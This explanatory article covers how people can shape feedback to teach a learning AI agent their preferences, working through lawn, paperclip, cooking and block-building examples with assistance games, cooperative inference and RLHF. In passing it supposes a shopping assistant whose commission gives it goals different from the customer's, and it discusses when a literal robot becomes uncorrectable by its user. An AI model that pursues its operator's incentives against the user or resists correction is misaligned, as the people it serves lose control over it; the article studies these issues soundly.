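# How people can design feedback to teach a learning AI agent their preferences

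## A human who knows the agent is learning

Engineers rarely manage to write down a complete objective, so many AI systems learn what people want from human feedback. Researchers in this field call such a system an agent, or often a robot, even if it has no body. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, lists several forms of feedback, including demonstrations, numerical ratings, critiques, comparisons and remarks in ordinary language. After each piece of feedback, the agent revises its estimate of the person's preferences and acts on the new estimate.

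People often know that an agent is learning from them. A listener may skip a song she enjoys because she fears that the streaming service will recommend dozens like it. Her skip is then a poor guide to how much she liked the song, but it makes sense if she wants better recommendations later. Economists would call the human the sender, because she knows her own preferences and signals them, and the agent the receiver, because it acts on the signal.

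People do behave this way when they have a reason to. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave 750 participants a custom music player and told them different things about how its algorithm learned. Those told that it learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it learned mainly from listening time. Half of all participants also expected personal recommendations at the end, and they behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure, which is hard to explain if people were only trying to please the experimenters. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported steering the algorithms they use at home, while a sizeable group said they had no wish to.

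Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found a similar shift in five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants changed their choices to teach an AI the routines they wanted. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a report from WashU, the researchers' university.

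### What a walk on the pavement means

In the models that follow, an agent's beliefs are probabilities over the preferences the human might have. The agent uses Bayes' rule to turn its probabilities before a piece of feedback (the prior) into its probabilities after it (the posterior). It multiplies the prior probability of each possible preference by the probability that a person with that preference would have given this feedback, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

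That second factor requires a model of the human, and a small example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows how much depends on that model. An agent watches a person walk to a goal. It already knows that she is happy for anyone to use the pavement, but not whether grass is fine or off limits. It starts with a prior of one half for each possibility.

Suppose the person is a *literal human*, who acts to get the best immediate result without regard to what the agent will infer. If grass is off limits she takes the pavement. If grass is fine both routes suit her equally, and she takes each half the time. A *literal agent*, which interprets feedback as if it came from a literal human, sees her take the pavement and computes

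$$P(\text{off limits} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac23 .$$

The agent has learned a little from the person's walk, in which she didn't cross the grass. If she had crossed it, the agent would have become certain that walking on grass is fine, because a person who minded would never have done it.

A *pedagogic human* chooses an action partly for what it will teach. When grass is fine she can see that crossing it moves the literal agent's belief in "fine" to 1, while the pavement moves that belief down to 1/3. So she always crosses the grass. When grass is off limits she stays on the pavement as before. A *pragmatic agent*, which interprets feedback as chosen in order to teach, therefore draws a much stronger conclusion from the same walk:

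$$P(\text{off limits} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1 .$$

The agent reasons that she would have used the grass if she could. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) likens such an agent to a pragmatic listener in conversation, who considers why a speaker chose particular words. Milli and Dragan call it a pedagogic robot. The inference depends on the agent's assumption about the human. If she is literal and grass is fine, she will still take the pavement half the time, and the pragmatic agent will then be wrongly certain that she couldn't use the grass.

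The literal agent's caution has a price too. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give a general formula for it. Let *b* be the prior probability of the human's true preference, let *k* be the number of actions that are best under that preference, and let *m* be the number that are best under the one rival preference, with every action in the smaller set also belonging to the larger. After one such action from a perfectly rational literal human, the literal agent's posterior is

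$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)} .$$

On the lawn, *k* is 1 (only the pavement) and *m* is 2 (pavement or grass), so an even prior gives 2/3 again. A prior of 1/5 that grass is off limits gives only 1/3, so the agent still thinks grass is probably fine. A person who cares about her lawn has no better action than walking on the pavement, but she can repeat it. If the agent treats each walk as an independent choice, each one doubles the odds that grass is off limits, and an even prior rises to 2/3 after one walk, 4/5 after two and 8/9 after three. A pedagogic human facing a pragmatic agent needs only one walk to convey that grass is off limits.

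### Noisy choice and the literal reading of feedback

Real people slip, so most models replace the perfectly rational human with a noisy one. Under *Boltzmann rationality* the probability of an option grows exponentially with its value. If *r(c)* is the value of option *c* and *C* is the set of options, then

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))} .$$

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows without limit, she always picks the best option, or chooses evenly among those tied for best.

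Suppose stepping on off-limits grass is worth −1 to the person and everything else on the lawn is worth 0. With β = 1, a literal human who cares about the grass stays on the pavement about 73% of the time. The table shows what the agent concludes under several models of the human, starting from the even prior each time.

| The agent's model of the human | Chance of pavement if grass is fine | Chance of pavement if grass is off limits | Posterior for "off limits" after pavement |
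|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Literal, β = 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Literal, perfectly rational | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pedagogic, imperfect | 0.25 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Pedagogic, always picks the most informative route | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The imperfect teacher follows another rule that Milli and Dragan define, under which the human picks each demonstration with a probability proportional to the literal agent's resulting belief in the truth. They prefer this rule because they think it is unrealistic to expect a person to always find the most informative demonstration. The agent therefore becomes certain only in the extreme case where the teacher always does find it. Making the literal human more rational, however, never raises the posterior above two thirds, because the pavement is one of the two best routes for someone who does not mind the grass.

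Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the Boltzmann formula can model many kinds of feedback. They treat almost any human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which the agent may have to guess. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. In a demonstration, they are all the behaviours the person could have shown. When someone presses the off switch, the other option was to do nothing, so the agent learns that she preferred a halt to whatever it was about to do. They handle language by mapping each sentence to the behaviours that would satisfy it. In all these cases, the formula uses the value of the behaviour that the option stands for and leaves out the person's forecast of what the agent will conclude, so the agent interprets the feedback literally.

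Standard practice with language models is literal in the same sense. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to tune these models to people's preferences, starts with annotators comparing pairs of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the next step as supervised learning that uses the comparisons as labels to recover a hidden reward function. The usual choice, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the probability that an annotator prefers one response depend on the difference between the two rewards, which is the Boltzmann formula with two options. Under this model, an annotator who marks down a good answer to discourage a habit is indistinguishable from one who thought the answer was bad.

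Inverse reinforcement learning, the established method for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, normally assumes that the person does not know a robot is watching. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the researchers who proposed an alternative, illustrated this with the example of language in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. When a person talks to the system, it treats her speech only as a demonstration of how she would like it to talk, so she cannot use her words to describe what she wants.

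### Best response and equilibrium

When the human and the agent reason about each other, probability alone no longer determines what either will do, so the models use game theory. A *strategy* is a complete plan of what the human will do under each preference she might have, or what the agent will do after each thing it might see. A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a *common-payoff game*, both players always receive the same payoff.

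The lawn becomes such a game if we assign points. After the walk, the agent guesses whether grass is fine, and both players get one point if it is right. Both lose five points if the human walks on grass that is off limits. Against a literal human, the agent's best response is to guess "fine" after grass and "off limits" after pavement. The agent is right every time when grass is off limits and half the time when grass is fine, for an average of 3/4 of a point. The literal human's strategy is not a best response to that agent, because she would do better by always crossing the grass when it is fine, which raises the average to a full point. The agent's guesses are still a best response to her new strategy, so the pair is in equilibrium.

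The game also has a bad equilibrium, in which the human always takes the pavement, whatever she prefers, and the agent always guesses "off limits". They average half a point. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the agent would ignore a walk on the grass, and her choice of the pavement carries no information about her preference. A shared payoff therefore removes any motive to mislead but doesn't guarantee that the two players understand each other. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, attribute the difficulty to the lack of a common language and to the need for actions to earn reward and convey information at the same time.

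### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put these pieces into one definition. Their name for the model shortens to CIRL, and later work mostly uses the broader term *assistance game*: human and agent share the human's reward function, but only the human knows it. Formally the game is a tuple

$$\langle S,\ \{A^H, A^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \rangle .$$

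- *S* is the set of states of the world, for instance where the person and the agent are standing.
- *A^H* and *A^R* are the actions open to the human and to the agent.
- *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible values of the hidden reward parameter θ, such as "grass is fine" and "grass is off limits". The function *R* gives the reward for a state and a pair of actions once θ is fixed.
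- *P₀* is the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Chance draws a starting state and a value of θ from the prior. The human sees θ and the agent does not. At each step both act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's version the human moves first within each step and the agent replies. The best pair of strategies is the one that maximises the expected discounted sum

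$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

The definition includes no separate reward for teaching, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward creates the incentive. In the lawn example, grass is fine, the person walks first, and either route is worth 0 to her. The agent must then carry a parcel across. Its shortcut over the grass is worth +1 if grass is fine and −1 if it is off limits, while the pavement is worth 0. If she takes the pavement, a literal agent calculates the shortcut's expected value as 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and goes round. If she crosses the grass, it takes the shortcut and both gain 1. With γ = 0.9, choosing the grass is therefore worth 0.9 to her at the start, and choosing the pavement is worth 0. With γ = 0, the future does not count and she has no reason to teach. Similarly, in Cen and colleagues' model of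 music listeners, when only one round remains, the strategic user acts like the naive user, who corresponds to the literal human.

This setup makes the strong assumption that both players start from the same probabilities, *P₀*, and know that they do. Economists call this a *common prior*. To predict what the agent will conclude from her walk, the human needs to know both the prior and how the agent updates it, but few users of a real product know either.

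The agent also needs a model of how people respond. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trained an assistant for building tasks in the video game Minecraft, describes this requirement as a difference from RLHF. But the assistant gains nothing by deceiving the person who gives feedback, because its success depends on the true hidden reward and not on that feedback.

### Shared objectives and commitment

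Which model fits a situation depends partly on whether the human and the agent have the same goal. In an assistance game they do by definition. But a shopping assistant that earns its operator a commission may have a different goal from the customer's. A customer who suspects this has a reason to understate what she would pay, and the assistant then has a reason to give less weight to what she tells it.

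The other is whether the human can commit in advance to a rule for how her feedback will depend on the facts. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2023) calls this the fundamental difference between the two main economic theories of strategic communication. In cheap talk, the sender's messages are free to send, bind nobody and need not be true, so she sends whichever message suits her best at the time. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender chooses and announces her rule before she learns the facts (*Information Bargaining*, 2025). She then follows it even when a different signal would serve her better. A firm that publishes a grading rubric and leaves the grading to software comes close to this kind of commitment.

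Committing to a feedback rule in advance matters most when the human and the agent have different objectives. When their objectives match, the rule still helps them agree on what the feedback means, and the human has no temptation to break it. If their objectives differ and she cannot commit, the agent may still have reason to believe her feedback if giving it requires a sacrifice that someone with other preferences would not find worthwhile.

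## Feedback chosen to teach when both want the same outcome

In the lawn example, the person could teach the agent without giving up any reward, because both routes suited her equally well when grass was fine. Often, though, a demonstration also does part of the task, and the action that does the task best may not teach the agent well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved with a small example that a person who shares the agent's goal can do better by giving up a little reward now so that the agent learns more.

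### Paperclips and staples

A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. While the agent watches, she makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The agent then takes a single turn alone, in which it can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. At the start, the agent considers every value of θ equally likely. Each receives the total value of everything the two of them make.

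A literal human makes two paperclips if θ is above 1/2, two staples if it is below, and one of each only if it is exactly 1/2. The agent's best response depends only on the average θ it expects after watching her. If she makes two staples, θ lies between 0 and 1/2, with an average of 1/4. The expected value is then 67.5 for 90 staples, 50 for the mixed batch and 22.5 for 90 paperclips. If she makes one of each, θ is 1/2, and the mixed batch is worth 50 while either of the others is worth 45. In all three cases, the agent does best by making the same mix as she did in larger numbers.

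| The person makes | The agent then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

A person who knows this should make one of each whenever 51 is the largest of the three totals, which happens when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 to 0.554). If θ = 0.49, making two staples is worth 1.02 to her and leads the agent to make 90 more, worth 45.9. Making one of each is worth 1 and leads the agent to make a batch worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the agent's.

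The agent has no reason to change its strategy in response. Making one of each still implies an average θ of 1/2, and making two staples now implies an average of about 0.22, so 90 staples looks even better than before. The two strategies are therefore in equilibrium, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify as the game's best.

The person teaches only when doing so improves the agent's batch by more than it reduces the value of her own. An agent that knew θ would choose the mixed batch whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, a slightly wider range than the one in which she makes one of each. At θ = 0.445, a mixed demonstration would improve the agent's batch by 0.05 but reduce the value of hers by 0.11, so she makes two staples.

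The example shows that acting optimally in isolation can be poor teaching, but the average gain here is small. Under the uniform prior, about 11% of people should make one of each, and they gain 2.5 points on average. Across everyone, the expected total rises only from 69 to about 69.3.

Longer demonstrations leave more room to teach. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human steered a robot around a grid in which some areas were worth more than others, and the robot then had to act alone from a random square. An expert demonstrator went straight to the richest area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. An instructive demonstrator visited both of the rich areas. To generate the instructive path, the researchers looked for the path τ with the highest value of

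$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2 .$$

Here φ(τ) summarises how close the path comes to various landmarks, and φ(τ)ᵀθ is the path's reward. The term φ_θ is the summary the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ, and η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to match that summary.

Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the instructive paths gave the robot lower *regret*, meaning that it lost less reward relative to a robot that knew θ. The robot interpreted every path literally, so the improvement came entirely from how the human chose the paths. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderately noisy human. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, while one that expects perfection predicts the same path for many different preferences and so cannot tell those preferences apart.

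The demonstrator in this experiment was a program that knew exactly how the robot learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nonetheless expect experienced users to start teaching this way. If they are right, the assumption that demonstrations come from an expert who is just doing the task will be wrong about the people who know the system best.

### Reasoning about each other's reasoning

In the lawn example, the literal agent reasoned about the literal human, the pedagogic human reasoned about the literal agent, and the pragmatic agent reasoned about the pedagogic human. This chain could continue, since the human could also anticipate the pragmatic agent.

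Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, studied what happens when a teacher and a learner carry this reasoning on without end. They look for two rules that are consistent with each other:

$$P_L(h \mid d) = \frac{P_T(d \mid h)\, P_{L_0}(h)}{P_L(d)}, \qquad P_T(d \mid h) = \frac{P_L(h \mid d)\, P_{T_0}(d)}{P_T(h)} .$$

Here, *h* is a possible preference and *d* is a piece of feedback. *P_L* describes the agent's conclusions and *P_T* the human's choices. *P_L₀* is the agent's prior, and *P_T₀* is how inclined the human is to give each piece of feedback before she thinks about teaching. The denominators make the probabilities add up to one. The left-hand equation is Bayes' rule for an agent that knows how the human chooses. In the right-hand equation, the human favours feedback that leads the agent to believe in her actual preference.

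To solve the equations, one starts with the literal human and applies them in turn until the numbers settle. On the lawn, with an even prior, this gives:

| Round | Chance of pavement if grass is fine | Posterior for "off limits" after pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 10 | 1/20 | 20/21 |

Round 1 is the literal pair from the previous section, and round 2 is Milli and Dragan's imperfect teacher with an agent that understands her. If both sides reason through enough rounds, the posterior approaches 1, so even a teacher who chooses in proportion to the agent's belief conveys "off limits" with near certainty.

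That result depends on the literal human never stepping on grass that is off limits. Yang and colleagues proved that, when there are as many kinds of feedback as possible preferences, the process ends in certainty only if there is exactly one way to match every preference with its own compatible kind of feedback. In the lawn example, "off limits" can only be matched with walking on the pavement, so "fine" must be matched with walking on the grass. If a noisy human occasionally walks on forbidden grass, the opposite matching is also possible, and the process can't end in certainty.

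Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, supply what is needed to calculate the effect. They showed that the process always converges, and that certain ratios in the starting table survive every round. For the lawn with a Boltzmann human, those ratios imply a final posterior of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta/2}} .$$

More reasoning about each other helps the two players little if the literal behaviour they start from is almost random. With β = 1, unlimited reasoning raises the posterior only from 0.59 to 0.62, while with β = 3 it raises it from 0.66 to 0.82.

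These calculations cover a single piece of feedback. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) extends them to a series. Between rounds, the agent updates its beliefs, and both players recompute their strategies from the new beliefs.

### Teaching for the sake of the task

In cooperative inference, the teacher cares only about what the learner believes. In an assistance game, a correct belief is useful only if it leads the agent to act better, and teaching it may lose more reward than it gains. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* combines the two ideas in a *Bellman recursion*, which calculates the value of an action from the value of the situation that follows.

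Let *Q* be the total reward the team can expect if the state is *s*, the agent's belief is *b*, the players take actions *a^H* and *a^R*, and the human's true preference is θ. The human sees the agent's action begin before she picks her own, and chooses with Boltzmann noise:

$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big) .$$

The agent knows this and updates its belief to match:

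$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\; b(\theta) .$$

The value of the two actions is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

$$Q = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\,Q'\,] .$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward and *Q′* is the value at the next step, when the agent's belief is *b′*. E is the average over the next state and the human's next noisy choice. The agent takes the action with the highest expected *Q* under its new belief. The human is pedagogic because *Q* includes the effect of her action on *b′*, and therefore on all the agent's later actions.

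The equations are circular because the next belief depends on how the human chooses, her choice depends on *Q*, and *Q* depends on the next belief. The method works backwards from the last step of the task and at each step looks for values that satisfy all the equations together.

In one worked example, a human and a robot are cooking together. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad, which needs chopped spinach. On her second turn, she does nothing. A pragmatic robot infers that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, so it helps with the soup. A literal robot that sees the same actions never works out which dish she wants.

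With four possible recipes and a uniform prior, the computed success rates were as follows.

| How rational the human is | Literal pair | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

A fairly reliable human who teaches does better than a flawless one who does not. But at β = 1, the human makes so many mistakes that teaching barely helps. These calculations all assume that the human behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts, so they measure the value of teaching when the two understand each other.

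### Larger cooking tasks

Even small assistance games were hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that an imaginary coordinator could stand in for both players. At each step, the coordinator gives the agent an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each preference she might have, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of preferences. With three actions and six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules, and the coordinator must consider each one with each of the agent's actions.

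Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid this search. When the solver evaluates a plan σ for the agent, it already knows how the agent would respond to anything the human does. The human knows her own preference, so the solver can calculate what each of her actions is worth:

$$Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s') .$$

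Here *s* includes the human's preference as well as the state of the kitchen, *v(a^H)* is the plan that the agent will follow after her action, and α gives the value of a plan in each state. The solver keeps only her best action:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma) .$$

The shortcut doesn't make the solution worse, because a rational human would never have taken the discarded actions. To model an imperfect human, the solver replaces the maximum with an average weighted by how likely she is to take each action. The method works with Boltzmann choice or any other model in which her choices depend on *Q_H*.

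With three recipes and two ingredients, the solving time fell from 395 seconds to 0.11, about 3,500 times faster. With four or more recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved games with up to six recipes in under half a second. Adding ingredients makes the game harder for both methods to solve, because it gives each player more actions. With three ingredients, the older method failed to finish in two hours, while the new one took five seconds. An approximate version handled a game with about ten billion states, though Malik and colleagues caution that this is still far from the real world.

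The faster method made it possible to study how the players teach in larger games. In one, a sandwich takes one meat and two bread, and soup takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The agent starts by preparing meat. A literal human may start with any ingredient if she wants soup, and with meat or bread if she wants a sandwich, so her first move often leaves the agent unsure. A pedagogic human starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the agent infers that she wants a sandwich, because she would have started with tomatoes if she wanted soup. Across versions with different numbers of recipes, the pedagogic and pragmatic pair always made the right dish, while the literal pair failed up to half the time.

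Teaching also made up for some human error. In simulations with four recipes, Malik and colleagues varied how the human behaved and how the agent had learned to expect her to behave. Teams with a pedagogic human succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, even when her choices were noisy. Teams with a literal human succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she was not. A pilot study found some encouraging signs that real people teach when they work with a robot, but the researchers call it very preliminary. Other evidence suggests that people often do not fit the pedagogic model.

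### Settling on a convention

Doing nothing means "sandwich" only to an agent that shares the convention. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* gives a simpler case, in which a person presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. She should press the button that matches the object she wants if the agent fetches the matching colour, and the other button if it fetches the opposite colour. Both conventions are equilibria, and both always get her the object she wants. But if she follows one and the agent follows the other, it always brings the wrong object, which is worse than if it ignored the buttons and guessed.

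Some conventions work better than others. In the paperclip game, suppose that the agent takes two staples as a request for 90 paperclips, and two paperclips as a request for 90 staples. A person who cares only about paperclips will then make two staples and get 90 points. If she made two paperclips instead, the agent would make staples and she would get only 2 points. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so this convention is also an equilibrium, even though the opposite convention would give her 92 points.

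A designer can compute the best pair of strategies for the person and the agent, but can't make the person follow theirs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how two independent players would come to agree. People may settle on whichever convention stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a *focal point*. For example, most people would expect a blue button to bring a blue object.

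The starting table in cooperative inference serves as a focal point, because it records what each piece of feedback would mean if nobody were teaching. An action that a preference rules out in this table never comes to signal that preference. In the lawn example, crossing the grass therefore can't come to mean "keep off the grass". Wang and colleagues describe the process as selecting one shared representation from the starting table, so players who begin with the same literal meanings will arrive at the same convention. With two unmarked buttons, the table favors neither meaning, so the agent's belief stays at one half however long the players reason.

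Exaggerating their initial leanings helps the human and the agent if they lean the same way, but hurts if they start with slightly different ideas. Suppose each gives 60% to the matching colour and 40% to the other. If the human presses buttons and the agent interprets them in those proportions, she gets the right object 52% of the time. If they both exaggerate the difference by raising each number to the fifth power and rescaling, 60% becomes 88% and the success rate rises to 79%. But if the agent leans 60% towards the opposite colour instead, they succeed 48% of the time without exaggeration and only 21% with it.

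Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, proved a general version of this result. When players favour better options only moderately, small differences in their starting assumptions change their strategies only slightly. The more they concentrate on the single best option, the more those differences affect their strategies, which can become completely mismatched. In the paper's simulations, carrying the reasoning through to the end also worked better than stopping after one step, and stopping early made communication more sensitive to such differences.

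A technical note on the forum LessWrong, *general cooperative inverse rl convergence*, gives conditions under which a human and a robot that interact indefinitely will approach an equilibrium. The human must learn to act optimally in the long run. Whenever the robot keeps misjudging the value of its actions, she must also be able to correct it and be worse off if she doesn't. According to the note, these are very strong assumptions, and the equilibrium may still be a poor one.

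### What a literal agent cannot learn in one step

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look for games in which a single action fully reveals to the agent what the human wants. Their example is a building task with four blocks, in which the human wants one of two shapes. The human places the first block, which doesn't reveal which shape, and the robot puts another on top. Each then has one block left. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The team gains a point for every correct block and loses a point for every wrong one.

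| Human's block, then robot's block | Reward if she wants the wide shape | Reward if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

A perfectly rational literal human who wants the wide shape always places her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either position is correct and she picks each half the time. Let *b* be the robot's prior probability that she wants the wide shape. When a literal robot sees her place a block at the side, its posterior is

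$$\frac{2b}{1+b} .$$

The formula is the same as in the lawn example, with one best action under the true preference and two under its rival. A prior of 0.2 again rises only to 1/3, but this time the person cannot repeat her signal because she has no more blocks. The robot builds the tall shape unless its posterior for the wide one reaches 1/2, which requires a prior of at least 1/3.

A person who wants the wide shape then has no way to get it. If she places her block at the side, the robot puts the last one on top. If she places hers on top, the robot takes that as proof she wants the tall shape and puts the last one at the side. Either way, the result is the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot *incorrigible* in the short term, because nothing she does can correct it in time. A more rational human would not help, since the calculation already assumes she is perfectly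 rational.

### Certainty after one action

Their solution goes through four levels of reasoning once: the literal human (H0), the literal robot (R1), the pedagogic human (H2) and the pragmatic robot (R3). Only R3 acts in the real world, and the other three are models it uses to plan.

The method works only if R1 sometimes makes mistakes. R1 chooses with Boltzmann noise, and the designer sets its rationality parameter, β^R. The calculation below uses a prior of 0.2 and β^R = 1.

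1. H0 behaves as described above, so R1's belief in the wide shape becomes 1/3 after a side block and 0 after a top block.
2. After a side block, R1 values another side block at 2/3 and a top block at 4/3. With its noise, it still places the side block 34% of the time. After a top block it knows that she wants the tall shape, and it wrongly adds another top block only 12% of the time.
3. H2 uses those percentages to work out what each of her actions is worth:

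| H2's action | Value if she wants the wide shape | Value if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

4. H2 therefore goes to the side for the wide shape and to the top for the tall one. R3 knows this, so when it sees a side block it is certain that she wants the wide shape, and it completes it.

When she wants the tall shape, H0 does not care where she puts her block, but H2 prefers the top because it leaves R1 less uncertain and so less likely to make a mistake. Once H2 always chooses the top for the tall shape, a block at the side can only mean she wants the wide one. The same reasoning works for any prior probability of the tall shape between 0 and 1.

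R3 can be certain only if H2 always picks the action with the higher value. If she chooses with Boltzmann noise, the same formulas give R3 a posterior after a side block of 0.31 when her rationality parameter is 1, 0.71 when it is 5, and 0.95 when it is 10. R3 would build the right shape in the last two cases, but with a very noisy human it does no better than a literal robot.

The designer's choice of β^R matters just as much. If R1 never made mistakes, with a prior of 0.2 it would build the tall shape whatever the human did. Both of her actions would be worth the same to her under either goal, so H2 would have no reason to send different signals. Even at β^R = 5, her two actions differ in value by only about 0.07 points. A human with a rationality parameter of 10 would often miss such a small difference, and R3's posterior after a side block would be only 0.33. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac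 show that, for priors below 1/3, the human's rationality must grow exponentially with β^R for her signal to stay clear. Their guarantee covers the limit in which she is perfectly rational and notices any difference, however small.

### When one round is enough

Two conditions make this single round of reasoning optimal. First, H2's best actions for different goals must not overlap, so that every action she might take identifies one goal. Second, after her signal, the team must still be able to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The block task meets both conditions, because side then side earns the full 2 points for the wide shape, and top then side earns the full 2 points for the tall one.

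The robot knows the goal after one action, and the signal did not reduce the team's payoff, so the team earns as much as any fully informed team could. No other pair of strategies can earn more, and the players share a payoff, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The pair is therefore in equilibrium. This proof holds however long the rest of the task is, because the robot already knows the goal.

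Their algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, checks the conditions as it runs. For each human action, it computes R1's posterior and noisy reply, then uses these to compute H2's values. It then lists H2's best actions for each goal. If an action appears under two goals or would prevent the team from earning the maximum, the algorithm reports that the game does not qualify. Otherwise, it returns a table of which action signals which goal. Its running time grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

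Many games will not meet the theorem's conditions. The human needs at least as many actions as there are goals, but the paperclip game has three actions and infinitely many values of θ. Teaching also lowers the human's immediate reward in that game, since a person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 by making one of each. One round of best responses still reaches an equilibrium there, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the games in which one action signals several goals and the robot needs more steps to tell them apart.

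They tested the method only on the two-shape task, without human subjects. They did this by computing the robot's beliefs for different priors and levels of rationality. The model also assumes that the human knows the robot's prior, but she may well be wrong about it.

Some researchers have objected that a pragmatic robot relies too heavily on the human teaching as expected. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that, even if the robot's model of the human is wrong, she has more control over it than over a literal robot. In *One Step to Alignment*, an undergraduate thesis on the same result, Lazarski (2026) calls a pragmatic robot corrigible by design. In the block task she has more control because there is always an action that gets her each shape, but she has to choose that action. Suppose that one person in five wants the wide shape and that everyone behaves like the perfectly rational literal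 human. A literal robot with the correct prior always builds the tall shape and earns 1.6 points on average. The pragmatic robot builds the right shape for everyone who wants the wide one but for only half of those who want the tall one, and averages 1.2. It does at least as well as the literal robot only if people who want the tall shape place their block on top at least three times out of four.

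## What happens when people teach differently from the agent's model of them

In the block task, the pragmatic robot did at least as well as the literal one only if people who wanted the tall shape usually placed their block on top. We can't calculate how often they would do this. Some evidence on how people teach comes from experiments in which one group did a task and another showed someone how to do it.

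### Doing a task and showing it

For *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues recruited 60 people online to steer a marker around a small grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the yellow tile ended the round and earned 10 points, and white tiles were worth 0. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Participants first practised with all eight, learning by trial and error which colours were dangerous and then applying that knowledge on a new grid.

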